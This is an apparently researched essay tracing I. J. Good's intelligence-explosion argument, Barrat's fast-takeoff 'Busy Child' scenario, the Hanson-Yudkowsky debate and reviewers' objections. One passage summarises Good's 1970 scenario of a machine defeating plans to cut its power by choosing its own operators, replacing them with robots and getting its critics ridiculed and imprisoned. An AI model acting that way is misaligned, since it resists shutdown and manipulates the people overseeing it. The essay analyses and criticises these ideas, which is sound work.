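# James Barrat on I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and fast takeoff

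## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, 1959 to 1965

James Barrat is a documentary filmmaker whose 2013 book *Our Final Invention* warns about machines more intelligent than people. The book takes its central idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. In the chapter *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat calls Good's argument "a simple and elegant proof" and recounts a trip to Virginia to ask Good's friends how he arrived at it.

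Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician. In his curriculum vitae, Good (2004) described himself as the main statistician at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, under Alan Turing, Hugh Alexander and Max Newman in turn. He also claimed credit for more than half of the theory for using Colossus, an early electronic computer that the codebreakers ran against German teleprinter ciphers. After the war he taught at Manchester and then spent eleven years at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He was a professor at Virginia Tech from 1967. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) counts him among the founders of modern Bayesian inference, the branch of statistics that revises degrees of belief as evidence comes in.

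Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. The modern word is superintelligence, and Barrat writes ASI, for artificial superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI about as capable as a person across intellectual tasks in general. In an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which design better ones again, leaving human intelligence far behind. Self-improvement is an AI's work on its own program, or on its successors, that makes further work of this kind more effective. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast (or hard) takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, too short for people to respond. A slow takeoff takes years or longer, or has large and visible effects well before superintelligence arrives.

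### The IBM lecture

Barrat dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to talks Good gave in 1962, and says IBM asked Good to evaluate a machine called the Perceptron two years before that. Both dates are too late. Good's curriculum vitae puts the IBM consultancy in 1958 and 1959, and *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) already contains the idea. Good gave the paper as a lecture at IBM's research laboratory on 17 December 1958, and IBM printed it the following June. The idea may be older still, since in 1965 Good also cited a book review he published in 1951 as a source for it.

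Most of the lecture is about the Perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial neurons with partly random connections. An experimenter trains it by reinforcing the responses that seem right. Good thought little of the mathematics, and noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, but he found the approach reasonable. By Good's definition, an organisation with an aim and a procedure for trying to achieve it learns if it uses experience to modify the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modifying the procedure is itself a procedure, "type II", which experience can also improve, and so on. Good did not link this hierarchy of procedures to the explosion, but the argument on the lecture's last page has much the same structure, with whole machines in place of procedures.

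Good argued in a few sentences that once someone has designed a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", its owners can set it to work designing an even better one. An "explosion" will then clearly occur, he wrote. People will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and will no longer need to work. Whether this leads to a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race" will depend on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Extinction was one of Good's two outcomes from the start, which matters for Barrat's later claim that Good changed his mind.

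Good also expected the transition to be fast, because he thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". He did not define the phrase, which calls to mind the critical mass of a nuclear chain reaction. If he was right, machines below that size would be of little use, and then a slightly larger one would be good enough to design its successors. There would be "only a very short transition period" between a time when no machine was much good and a time when excellent ones were plentiful. Good made no estimate of how long a machine would need to design a better one, so if machines well short of the critical size turn out to be useful, he would lose his reason for expecting a short transition.

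Good argued that work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and "give human beings a chance to adapt to the future situation". He did not explain how. Presumably he had in mind that a program on an ordinary computer can play checkers or prove theorems in geometry without being anywhere near the size of a brain, so useful results would come in steps and people would see them coming. The first person to predict a sudden takeoff in print thus also treated its speed as something research policy could change.

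### The 1965 paper

The version that people quote is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965 in the series *Advances in Computers*. Good wrote the first draft in April 1963, after giving talks in Los Angeles and to the IEEE, the electrical engineers' institute. Like the lecture, the paper is mostly about something else, in this case a theory of how groups of neurons store and recall meanings. Good discusses the intelligence explosion in about a page near the beginning and a few lines at the end.

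"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good gave no immediate argument for this claim. The closest he came was a remark a little later that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Barrat explains the claim by pointing to the arms race, pollution and war of the period.

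Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected that the builders would have to ask the machine how to control it, rather than already knowing how.

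Good dealt with two objections. The first came from a science fiction story he had read, in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself, gradually and "out of all recognition", by acquiring new equipment. The second came from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the money. He did not derive the factor of two, which concerns cost, not time. It shows that he thought the gap between ordinary human intelligence and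 ultraintelligence was narrow.

Since the first machine would be very expensive, Good tried to estimate what it would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had put the value to the world of John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine must be worth far more than one clever economist, "although the sign is uncertain", and suggested a megakeynes, a million times Carter's figure. His joke about the sign had a serious point, that the machine's effects might be enormous and bad. He also mentioned that the human race might become redundant, and asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether its owners should dismantle it once it was obsolete. Simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars apiece, might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, and even that might be hard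 to raise without building the machine first.

In the conclusions he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This was more cautious than his forecast at IBM, where he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which meant between about 1972 and 1988. That guess assumed that it would come within a century, which he considered odds-on. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

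The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good had expected. His prediction about its design was more accurate. He expected the first one to be a very large artificial neural network, working in parallel, that learned language from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does, though he also imagined its neurons communicating through tiny radio sets. The missed date is some evidence about Good's skill as a forecaster but very little about whether an intelligence explosion would occur, because his argument concerns what would follow once the machine existed.

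### The argument as premises and conclusion

Good's paragraph is so compressed that it is hard to see where one could disagree with it. The philosopher David Chalmers set it out as a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the word "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion and builds the case in three steps:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, before long (Chalmers allows centuries).
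2. If there is, there will soon afterwards (within decades) be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon afterwards (again within decades) be superintelligence, which he pitches as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

It follows that there will be superintelligence. Each line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters could include a war, a ban, or machines that see no advantage in making their own replacements. Chalmers thought the explosion was most likely to fail because of active prevention or a lack of motivation. His quotation of Good stops just before the words about docility, an omission that Barrat complains is almost universal.

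Good's 1965 inference starts from a machine he defines as far more intelligent than any person, so it doesn't address how AI would get there from human level. Good had only his guess about doubling the cost to support that step. Chalmers supports it separately by arguing that engineers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm after the first version works, so if they reach human-level AI by such a method, they should soon be able to go beyond it. He concedes that some methods can't be extended this way. For example, copying a human brain more and more exactly does not produce a more intelligent brain.

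Good's reasoning covers the step from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence, and Chalmers restates it as an induction. The first machine that is more intelligent than its creator exceeds it by some amount δ. If every machine that exceeds its creator by at least δ can create another that exceeds it by at least δ, the chain can continue indefinitely, and enough steps will produce superintelligence. Chalmers calls this condition the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. Good does not state this assumption in his paragraph, and writes instead that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

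### How much better, how soon, for how many rounds

Good's premises are compatible with an explosion, but also with a series of improvements that levels off. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but if the gains keep halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began. With a steady gain of 10% per generation, intelligence would increase a hundredfold within 49 generations.

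Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he leans towards thinking that the returns will hold up. He points out that fairly small differences in ability among people lead to large differences in what they design. Turing, for example, came up with the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is a fair reason to think that a cleverer designer can produce much better designs. It is weaker evidence that the gains would continue through a long chain of designers, since nobody has seen the effect repeat over dozens of generations, each working on a harder problem than the last. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure the returns directly.

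Even a steady 10% gain per generation doesn't determine the timing, since forty-nine generations take seven weeks at one a day and 49 years at one a year. Chalmers gets his "soon after" by adding the premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. He also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from what he calls the speed explosion, an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total never exceeds four years, at least until physical limits intervene. Either explosion could happen without the other, and Good's 1965 inference concerns only intelligence.

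Later writers have tended to read speed into Good's famous paragraph. Barrat's paraphrase describes the explosion as "a rapid increase in intelligence", and Chalmers, in a reply to his critics also called *The Singularity*, makes "rapid" part of the definition. Good's paragraph contains neither that word nor any other indication of time. He did mention speed earlier, in the IBM lecture, where he spoke of a "very short transition period". This gives some support to Barrat, whose own scenario has an AI going from human level to a thousand times human intelligence in two days. But Good put no figure on "very short", and he made it conditional on machines being of little use until they were nearly large enough to set off the explosion.

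## Barrat's account of Good's later pessimism

Good died in April 2009. Barrat later drove to Blacksburg, the home of Virginia Tech, to talk to Good's friends. He got a copy of a note in which Good said he suspected that ultraintelligent machines would lead to human extinction. Barrat calls this a late "U-turn", and ends his chapter by saying that he and Good had both come to believe the explosion would not end well.

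Barrat's main sources were Golde Holtzman, a statistician who had a standing Saturday dinner with Good, and Leslie Pendleton. Pendleton became Good's assistant in 1980, after he had gone through ten secretaries in thirteen years, and looked after his paperwork for the rest of his life. Barrat asked her whether Good ever discussed the intelligence explosion, and whether a computer could save the world again. She replied that Good had changed his mind about the explosion, but said she would have to look through his papers before she could tell Barrat more.

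The answer surprised Barrat, who had always grouped Good with optimists like the futurist Ray Kurzweil, although he had already found reasons to doubt Good's optimism in the 1965 paper. He complains that people who quote Good usually leave out the opening sentence about human survival and the proviso that the machine must be docile. Barrat infers from the proviso that Good knew such machines "could blow up in our faces". He also quotes a 1962 essay in which Good expected intelligent machines to cause overpopulation, by eliminating disease, and unemployment, by designing low-grade robots. The machines would then have to suggest remedies for these problems. Barrat's own chapter therefore shows that Good was both hopeful and worried in the 1960s.

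### Codebreaking and the hope of rescue

Barrat thought the Second World War helped explain why Good had believed human survival depended on a machine. Holtzman told him that three things stirred Good's feelings: the war, the Holocaust, and the fate of Alan Turing, whom a British court convicted in 1952 for a homosexual relationship. Barrat reasoned that because machines had helped Good and his colleagues defeat a mortal threat in the 1940s, Good could well have hoped that a far more intelligent machine would deal with the threats of the 1960s, including the Soviet Union, the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy. Barrat admits that he made this connection himself and that Bletchley Park did not lead directly to the idea of the intelligence explosion.

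Good gave a different account of what prompted the paper. The statistician David Banks, a former pupil, interviewed him on 23 December 1993 and published the interview as *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks 1996). Good told him that two things had "provoked" the 1965 paper: Rosenblatt's Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb about how groups of neurons learn. Barrat also reports this and treats it as one influence among many.

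Other remarks in the interview give Barrat's suggestion some support. Good recalled discussing machine intelligence and automatic chess with Turing at Bletchley. He also told Banks that he left Manchester for GCHQ partly because the Cold War was heating up and he thought he could do more good in government service. He was evidently worried about the international situation and may have hoped that a machine would help. But he did not tell Banks that the codebreaking machines had given him this hope, and Barrat does not quote Holtzman or Pendleton saying so either.

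The dates also weaken the explanation. Barrat dates the idea to 1962, the year of the missile crisis, but Good had already described the explosion in his IBM lecture of 1958. Barrat may have dated the IBM work too late because Good mentions it in the Banks interview right after mentioning his departure from GCHQ, which was in 1959. Kennedy was assassinated seven months after Good completed the first draft of the 1965 paper. The crises of the early 1960s could have influenced the paper's opening sentence, but they can't explain the idea of the explosion.

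### The note of 1998

On Barrat's last day in Blacksburg, Pendleton remembered when Good had changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography as part of his acceptance speech. According to Barrat, Good submitted one, but no one read it aloud at the ceremony. Pendleton included a copy with other papers Barrat had requested, and Barrat read it in his car before driving home.

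Good wrote the biography in the third person. He quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, said he had written it during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects" that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". His reason was that "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over" because of international competition. He thought people were lemmings. He then repeated the 1965 paper's line that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

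A *deus ex machina* is the god whom a crane lowers onto the stage to rescue the characters at the end of a play. In the paper, Good used the line to make an engineering point. He expected people to model the first machine on the brain, but said nobody could guess the principles of later machines, which other machines would design. In 1998 the line appeared next to a remark about lemmings, where it suggests a machine that shares the faults of the people who built it. Good did not explain which meaning he intended then, and he may just have liked the joke.

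The change of word makes the sentence slightly odd, since the extinction of man now "depends on" the early construction of the machine. Presumably Good meant that building it would cause extinction. He was more definite about the takeover, which he *thought* people could not prevent, than about extinction, which he only *suspected* would follow. He expected the takeover because of competition, but he gave no separate reason for expecting the machines to let humanity disappear once they were in charge.

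In the first chapter of *Our Final Invention*, Barrat states that Good changed his mind and "concluded superintelligence itself was our greatest threat". This goes beyond the note, in which Good wrote "suspects" and did not compare superintelligence with nuclear war or any other threat. Good probably chose "suspects" deliberately. He had spent his career working on how to measure belief, and he told Banks that he had a "graded" philosophy because most things are a matter of degree.

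### How far one copy can be trusted

All the public evidence for the note seems to go back to the copy that Pendleton gave Barrat. The IEEE Computer Society's award page, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, cites his codebreaking and his work on early computers, and its short profile of him doesn't mention extinction. This omission gives little reason to doubt the note, because the profile repeats text from a longer biography, also called *Irving John (Jack) Good*, that the society published in 1995. Whoever prepared the award page apparently didn't use what Good sent in 1998.

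Barrat writes that probably only Pendleton knew the biography existed. But if Good submitted it, somebody at the Computer Society must have received it, and a copy may survive in the society's files. There may also be a copy in Virginia Tech's library. The library's guide, *Irving J. Good Papers*, covers forty-one bound volumes of Good's articles, interviews, lectures and correspondence, along with other papers, dated from 1925 to 2004 and open to researchers. It describes the collection only in general terms and does not mention the note. The last five volumes arrived in June 2016, nearly three years after Barrat's book came out. Good told Banks that the bound papers came to 8,932 pages up to 1990, and that he had promised copies to the university libraries of Oxford and Cambridge. Nobody appears to have published a second copy of the note from any of these places.

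People who repeat the story do not add to the evidence. A course page at Roanoke College, for example, reproduces the lines about competition and extinction but credits them to Barrat and his book. Pendleton's recollection isn't fully independent of the note. Before she found the note, she told Barrat that Good had changed his mind, but the occasion she later remembered was the award for which Good had written it. She may have been remembering the note rather than anything Good said to her.

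There are nevertheless good reasons to accept the passage as genuine. Pendleton had worked for Good for decades and had charge of his papers. The line about the *deus ex machina* matches the 1965 text, apart from an initial "But". Barrat also quotes accurately where he can be checked. His quotations from the Banks interview, including a joke about God sending coincidences to people who doubt Her existence, match the printed text. He is less reliable on details. He gives Good's birth year as 1915 instead of 1916 and places him in Hut 18 at Bletchley, though Good told Banks it was Hut 8. These slips don't suggest that he misquoted the note. A second copy could supply the context, since Barrat prints only a few sentences and marks an omission near the beginning.

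### Whether it was a U-turn

The case for Barrat's word is that Good reversed the most hopeful sentence he had written about ultraintelligent machines, and gave a reason absent from his earlier warnings. In 1970 Good had mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised international cooperation. By 1998 he thought competition between countries would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over.

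The argument from competition was already familiar. *AI Risk &amp; Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes a 1966 version by the author C. Maxwell Cade. Cade argued that a country led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly rise to world domination, so if Western countries held back, someone else would build the machine. Good adopted the argument after the Cold War, when the rivalry that had made it seem most urgent was over.

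Good's earlier warnings are evidence against a sudden turn to pessimism. At IBM he had named extermination as a possible outcome, and in the 1965 paper he named redundancy. He discussed the danger most fully in the 1970 paper, where he wrote that the repercussions of an ultraintelligent machine would be enormous, "good or bad", even if the chance of getting one soon was small. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and proposed his association with that in mind.

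In the same paper, Good rejected the idea that people could protect themselves by being ready to cut the machine's power, in a passage that lukeprog quotes at length. Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise its owners to pay them well, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace the operators with robots. It could arrange for the public to ridicule its opponents as "Ludditeniks", and later have the authorities imprison or execute them. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, if possible, as they should with politicians. Barrat thought of Good as an optimist when he set out for Blacksburg. This passage is far from optimistic, and Barrat's chapter doesn't discuss the 1970 paper.

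In 1970, Good considered what the world would be like after people had become redundant and extinct. He thought the society of machines would carry on in a complex and interesting way, but if machines cannot be conscious, there would be nobody to be interested. He gave this "zombie world" a utility of zero, which he considered better than the negative utility of the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. He had therefore thought about human extinction for decades.

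His last known statement on the subject before the note is more hopeful. In 1982, in another passage quoted by lukeprog, Good wrote that 2,500 years of philosophy had come nowhere near solving the problems that bear on the design of an ethical machine. He would not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them. This resembles his 1965 proposal that the machine tell people how to control it, and it has the same weakness: people would have to rely on the machine's answer about ethics before they knew whether its own ethics were sound. Somebody who expected the machine to cause human extinction would hardly recommend building it first. Good did not quite recommend this, but he still considered it an option in 1982.

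Good therefore seems to have become more pessimistic between 1982 and 1998. Banks interviewed him during that period, but the interview doesn't show when his view changed. Good talked about the neural networks and tiny radio transmitters in the 1965 paper. He said nothing about extinction, but Banks had not asked about the dangers. When Banks asked about his current work, Good named patterns in the masses of subatomic particles and the legal allocation of responsibility. The note looks like the afterthought of a retired man who had moved on to other subjects, and there is no sign of a longer argument behind it.

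"U-turn" fairly describes Good's change to one sentence, but it overstates the change in his views as a whole. He had always thought that ultraintelligent machines might save people or destroy them, and by 1998 he suspected that they would destroy them. He had also become more doubtful that anyone could influence the outcome, which he had still thought possible at IBM and again in 1970.

In the lines that Barrat quotes, Good did not discuss how quickly machines would improve or mention an intelligence explosion. Competition could keep countries from stopping, whether the takeoff lasted two days or fifty years. The takeover that Good imagined in 1970 would presumably have been slow, since it depended on job appointments and on turning public opinion against the machine's critics. His change of mind is a reason to count him among those who feared superintelligence, but it does not make him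 a supporter of the fast takeoff in Barrat's first chapter. There Barrat imagines machine generations that take seconds to mature, a detail he added to Good's idea, and then says that Good's term "intelligence explosion" named "the simple concept I've just outlined".

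## Barrat's fast takeoff, from the 2013 book to the 2025 book

*Our Final Invention* opens with a takeoff that lasts two days. In the first chapter, "The Busy Child", Barrat imagines an AI on a supercomputer that runs at 36.8 petaflops, which he puts at about twice the speed of a human brain. The AI's makers have named it the Busy Child. It is rewriting the part of its program that controls learning, problem solving and decision making, while also fixing its own bugs and measuring itself against a catalogue of IQ tests. Each rewrite takes minutes and adds 3% to its intelligence, and the gains compound.

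The makers see an intelligence explosion coming and disconnect the supercomputer from the internet and every other network. The AI passes human level, then reaches ten times that level, then a hundred times. After two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person and still improving. Barrat tells this as a story and does not argue for the 3% or the minutes in the chapter.

### Two days at 3% a rewrite

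The figures are consistent. A gain of 3% multiplies intelligence by 1.03, and about 234 such gains multiply it by 1,000 (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 1.03 ≈ 233.7). Two days contain 2,880 minutes, so an AI starting at human level has to finish a rewrite about every 12 minutes. Its intelligence then doubles roughly every five hours, reaching ten times human level after 16 hours and a hundred times after 32.

The two-day timeline depends almost entirely on the assumption that each rewrite takes 12 minutes. If the AI rewrote itself once a week, with the same 3% gain each time, it would need more than five months to double its intelligence and about four and a half years to make the same total gain. People would have time to respond while it happened.

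The result is also sensitive to small changes in the gains. If each percentage gain is 1% smaller than the last, so that the rewrites add 3%, 2.97%, 2.94% and so on, the AI never gets beyond about 20 times its starting level. After 234 rewrites it has reached about 15 times human level instead of 1,000. The makers could easily miss this decline, since the eleventh rewrite would still add 2.7%. An AI 15 times as intelligent as a person would still be a superintelligence, so shrinking gains would not make the Busy Child harmless.

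Barrat's assumption is cautious in one respect. An AI a thousand times more intelligent than a person should be far better at finding improvements than it was at human level, yet Barrat assumes it still needs 12 minutes to find a 3% improvement. This implies that improvements get harder to find at exactly the rate the AI gets better at finding them, and Barrat gives no reason why they should. Growth would speed up if the difficulty rose a little more slowly, and slow down if it rose a little faster.

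It is also unclear what "3% more intelligent" means. IQ tests rank people against one another, and no score corresponds to being a thousand times as intelligent as the average person. The calculation makes more sense if the percentages refer to something countable, such as how much useful design work the AI does in an hour.

### Five assumptions behind the scenario

For the Busy Child to become superintelligent in two days and leave everyone else behind, five things have to be true:

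1. Gains do not shrink. The two-hundredth rewrite must help as much as the first. Good needed the gains to continue in some form, but he never stated how large they would be. Barrat added the constant 3%.
2. Each round stays short. This is Barrat's addition, since Good did not estimate how long a machine would take to design a better one.
3. The AI needs no new hardware and no slow experiments. Barrat added this too, by sealing the AI inside one computer. Good had imagined a machine improving itself by acquiring new equipment.
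4. One system pulls ahead of all others. Barrat writes that the first advanced AI able to improve itself "is already the winner". Good wrote about a first ultraintelligent machine but did not claim that it would keep its lead, and at IBM he expected excellent machines to be plentiful soon afterwards.
5. Little warning comes before human level. Good did state this one, in his remark about a "critical size" below which machines would be of little use. In Barrat's version the makers have watched the AI grow from the intelligence of a cockroach to that of a rat and then an infant, but have not programmed it to be friendly to people, because it seemed harmless.

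The third assumption is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the story. The computer is only twice as fast as a brain and never gets any bigger, yet Barrat has the AI solving problems billions or even trillions of times faster than a person. Nearly all of that speedup would have to come from better software that solves each problem with around a billionth of the operations a brain uses. Barrat offers no evidence that such a gain is possible in designing AI. Computers achieve it in arithmetic, but brains are very inefficient at arithmetic. Ruling out slow experiments is just as demanding, because a single round could take weeks if the AI has to train a new system to test an idea.

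The fourth assumption depends partly on the second. If the leading AI rewrites itself every 12 minutes, it will be a thousand times more intelligent than a rival that reaches human level two days later. If each rewrite takes a week, the leader will be only about 30% ahead of a rival that is two months behind, and the rival might catch up by copying an idea or buying more computers.

Barrat doesn't hold to the fourth assumption throughout. Later in the first chapter he writes that there may suddenly be a thousand or ten thousand superintelligences, all working on how to make more. In a passage on the AI arms race, which Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes* reproduces, he writes that nobody will know who is ahead and that "the winner won't take all". He says the prize for winning is to be the first to confront the Busy Child. He seems to mean that the machine wins, whichever country or company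 builds it.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Barrat took much of this picture from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies the risks of superintelligence. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued about takeoff on a blog with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) in the same year as Barrat's book. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden takeoff.

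Yudkowsky argued that a single AI in one place could go from below human level to far above it in weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. His main reason was feedback, since an AI that improves its own program is improving the system making the improvements. Evolution produced human brains without becoming any better at designing them, and people have built science and industry with brains they could not redesign. He therefore considered the steady pace of past progress a poor guide to what a self-improving AI would do.

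Hanson thought that progress rarely comes from one place, because most innovations are small, rely on other people's innovations, and spread through trade, imitation and leaks. He expected AI developers to buy from and copy one another, as companies in other industries do, so that many would improve together and none would get far ahead. He still thought machine intelligence could cut the time in which the world economy doubles from about fifteen years to weeks or months.

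Much of their disagreement was about what intelligence consists of. If a few deep insights account for most of it, a small team might find the last one and get far ahead of everyone else. If it is mostly a vast amount of particular knowledge and skills, every developer has to build these up or trade for them, which takes time and keeps developers close together in capability. Barrat's Busy Child scenario fits Yudkowsky's side, at the fast end of his range of weeks to hours.

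Yudkowsky himself did not think the question of returns was settled. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he wrote that nobody had formally modelled the prospect of smarter agencies producing even smarter ones. He quoted Anders Sandberg, whose 2010 survey of models of technological speedup found "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Sandberg thought this might be both the most important and the hardest problem in the area.

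Yudkowsky called the missing quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment. It measures how much more intelligence an AI gets back when it puts its intelligence into making a better AI, and whether that ratio rises or falls as the process goes on. He reviewed evidence cited on each side, including the growth of the brain in human evolution, the steady improvement of computer chips and the record of chess programs. He then proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and state which historical facts would rule it out.

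The leading advocate of a sudden takeoff still expected an explosion, but he was treating Barrat's first assumption as an open research question in the same year that Barrat set the value at 3%. The paper probably appeared too late for Barrat to use, though the gap Sandberg described had been public since 2010.

### What reviewers made of the speed

Several reviewers accepted the fast takeoff without much discussion. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013) suggested that an AGI might become a superintelligence "in an eyeblink", and said it was difficult to see why an intelligence explosion would not follow human-level AI. It reasoned that a machine can change its own program with immediate effect, while living things have to wait for evolution. This shows only that software can change faster than species. A fairer comparison would be with human programmers, who can also change a program in seconds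 but may need months to find a change worth making.

In Reason's *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, Ronald Bailey agreed that an AGI working at machine speeds would soon make itself millions of times more intelligent than a person. He also described a proposal from the book to counter this, in which people would use the first AIs, under constraints, to help design their successors, and would require proof that each new version was safe before using it. The length of each round would then depend on how long the proof takes, which could be far more than 12 minutes.

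Allison Berke reviewed the book for the US Air Force's Air University in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, together with works by Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. She wrote that all three works imply that a human-level AI with plenty of computing power would quickly turn itself into a superintelligence. She did not challenge this, though she thought all three should have compared AI with earlier technologies whose feared effects never came about. Her condition of plentiful computing power fits Barrat's Busy Child badly, because that AI has one computer and no connection to any other.

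The sharpest criticism came from a 2014 post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, also titled *Our Final Invention*. Its author, Peter, called the idea that an AGI might become superintelligent in hours the weakest claim in the book. He wrote that a large fraction of the people who had worked on AGI considered it too improbable to deserve much attention, and that Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. He named only one of them, the computer scientist Eric Baum, so this is his impression of the field rather than a count. He is right that the argument is missing, at least from the first chapter, where Barrat presents the 3% and the minutes only as part of the story.

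Peter also asked why Barrat had not considered an AGI that takes years to become superhuman. He pointed out that the speed of the takeoff affects how plausible it is that the first AGI takes over the world, and that a reader who puts that chance at 1% may still want to know whether to worry. *Review: Our Final Invention* (2014), on the blog Quicksilber, was milder. It found Barrat more convincing on the dangers of superintelligence than on how soon it would come, and remarked that the quick step from AGI to superintelligence "may or may not be true".

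Seth Baum, a risk researcher who knew Barrat and advised MIRI without pay, reviewed the book on *Scientific American*'s blog network. He praised it but was "not so sure" that AI would transform the world as radically as Barrat expected. He had surveyed AGI researchers in 2009 and found them divided about what would happen and when. Baum did not discuss how long a takeoff would last, but his argument for acting early applies whether it takes two days or twenty years. He thought a major AI event was much more probable than a major asteroid impact, and that it would be hopeless to start resisting once AI was out of control.

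Barrat does not appear to have answered these reviewers in print. The closest he has come is saying in 2026 that people fail to see the danger because they have a hard time thinking about exponential growth. This does not address Peter's objection, because the dispute is about whether the doubling would continue and how long each doubling would take, not about where steady doubling leads.

### Barrat's view since 2013

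Barrat knew of the alternative to a fast takeoff. *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (Danaylov, 2013), a seventy-minute interview released the day the book came out, covered both hard and slow takeoff. Four years later, an interviewer for the blog Mountain Beltway asked him how much time would pass between AGI and superintelligence, and whether a hard takeoff was realistic.

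In that interview, *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), he gave no number of days. He argued that AGI would require all the tools needed for superintelligence. Machines that already programmed better than people would probably build AGI, so the explosion would be under way before AI reached human level. AGI was therefore "a landmark, not a stepping stone", and people would probably pass it "at a thousand miles an hour". He expected this around 2030, or possibly as early as 2025.

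This is a better argument than the Busy Child because it gives a reason to expect that AI won't stall at human level. It also weakens the fifth assumption, though Barrat did not draw this conclusion. If machines that program better than people have to come before AGI, their arrival would be a very visible warning, since such machines would be worth a great deal of money.

Barrat returned to the subject in a second book, *The intelligence explosion* (2025), which gives it three chapters, subtitled "lighting the fuse", "two roads to ignition" and "countdown". In his summary of the book, *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, Barrat writes that if people ever reach AGI, "things could escalate quickly". A machine as intelligent as a person might soon be able to improve itself and get caught in a feedback loop, and the consequences could throw economies and societies into chaos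 "before we have time to react".

The feedback loop and the lack of time to react come from the first book. The language is more cautious, using "if", "might" and "could", whereas the Busy Child chapter said that someone "will" create human-level AI and then superintelligence shortly after. The summary doesn't mention two days or any other period. Barrat still credits the idea to Good, but now describes Good's argument as starting from a machine as smart as a human instead of one far smarter.

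The reviews suggest that the setting has changed more than the thesis. According to Kirkus Reviews, Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* describes AIs that rapidly improve themselves and blames the urgency on fierce competition between companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Publishers Weekly reports that he expects a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent" than people, which would take four days at the Busy Child's pace, and criticizes him for including few other perspectives.

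Barrat again gave a figure for the speed of takeoff in May 2026, in an interview with WXXI, the public broadcaster in Rochester, New York (*The journalist who saw the AI threat coming*, 2026). He said that once an AI is as intelligent as people, its intelligence will double regularly, probably within days or months, "until the end of time". A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take ten days at one doubling a day or ten months at one a month. The Busy Child, the AI in his 2013 scenario, doubled every five hours, so even the faster version is about five times slower. Barrat was speaking off the cuff and did not present this as a revision. Still, ten months would give governments time to at least meet and pass laws, which two days would not.

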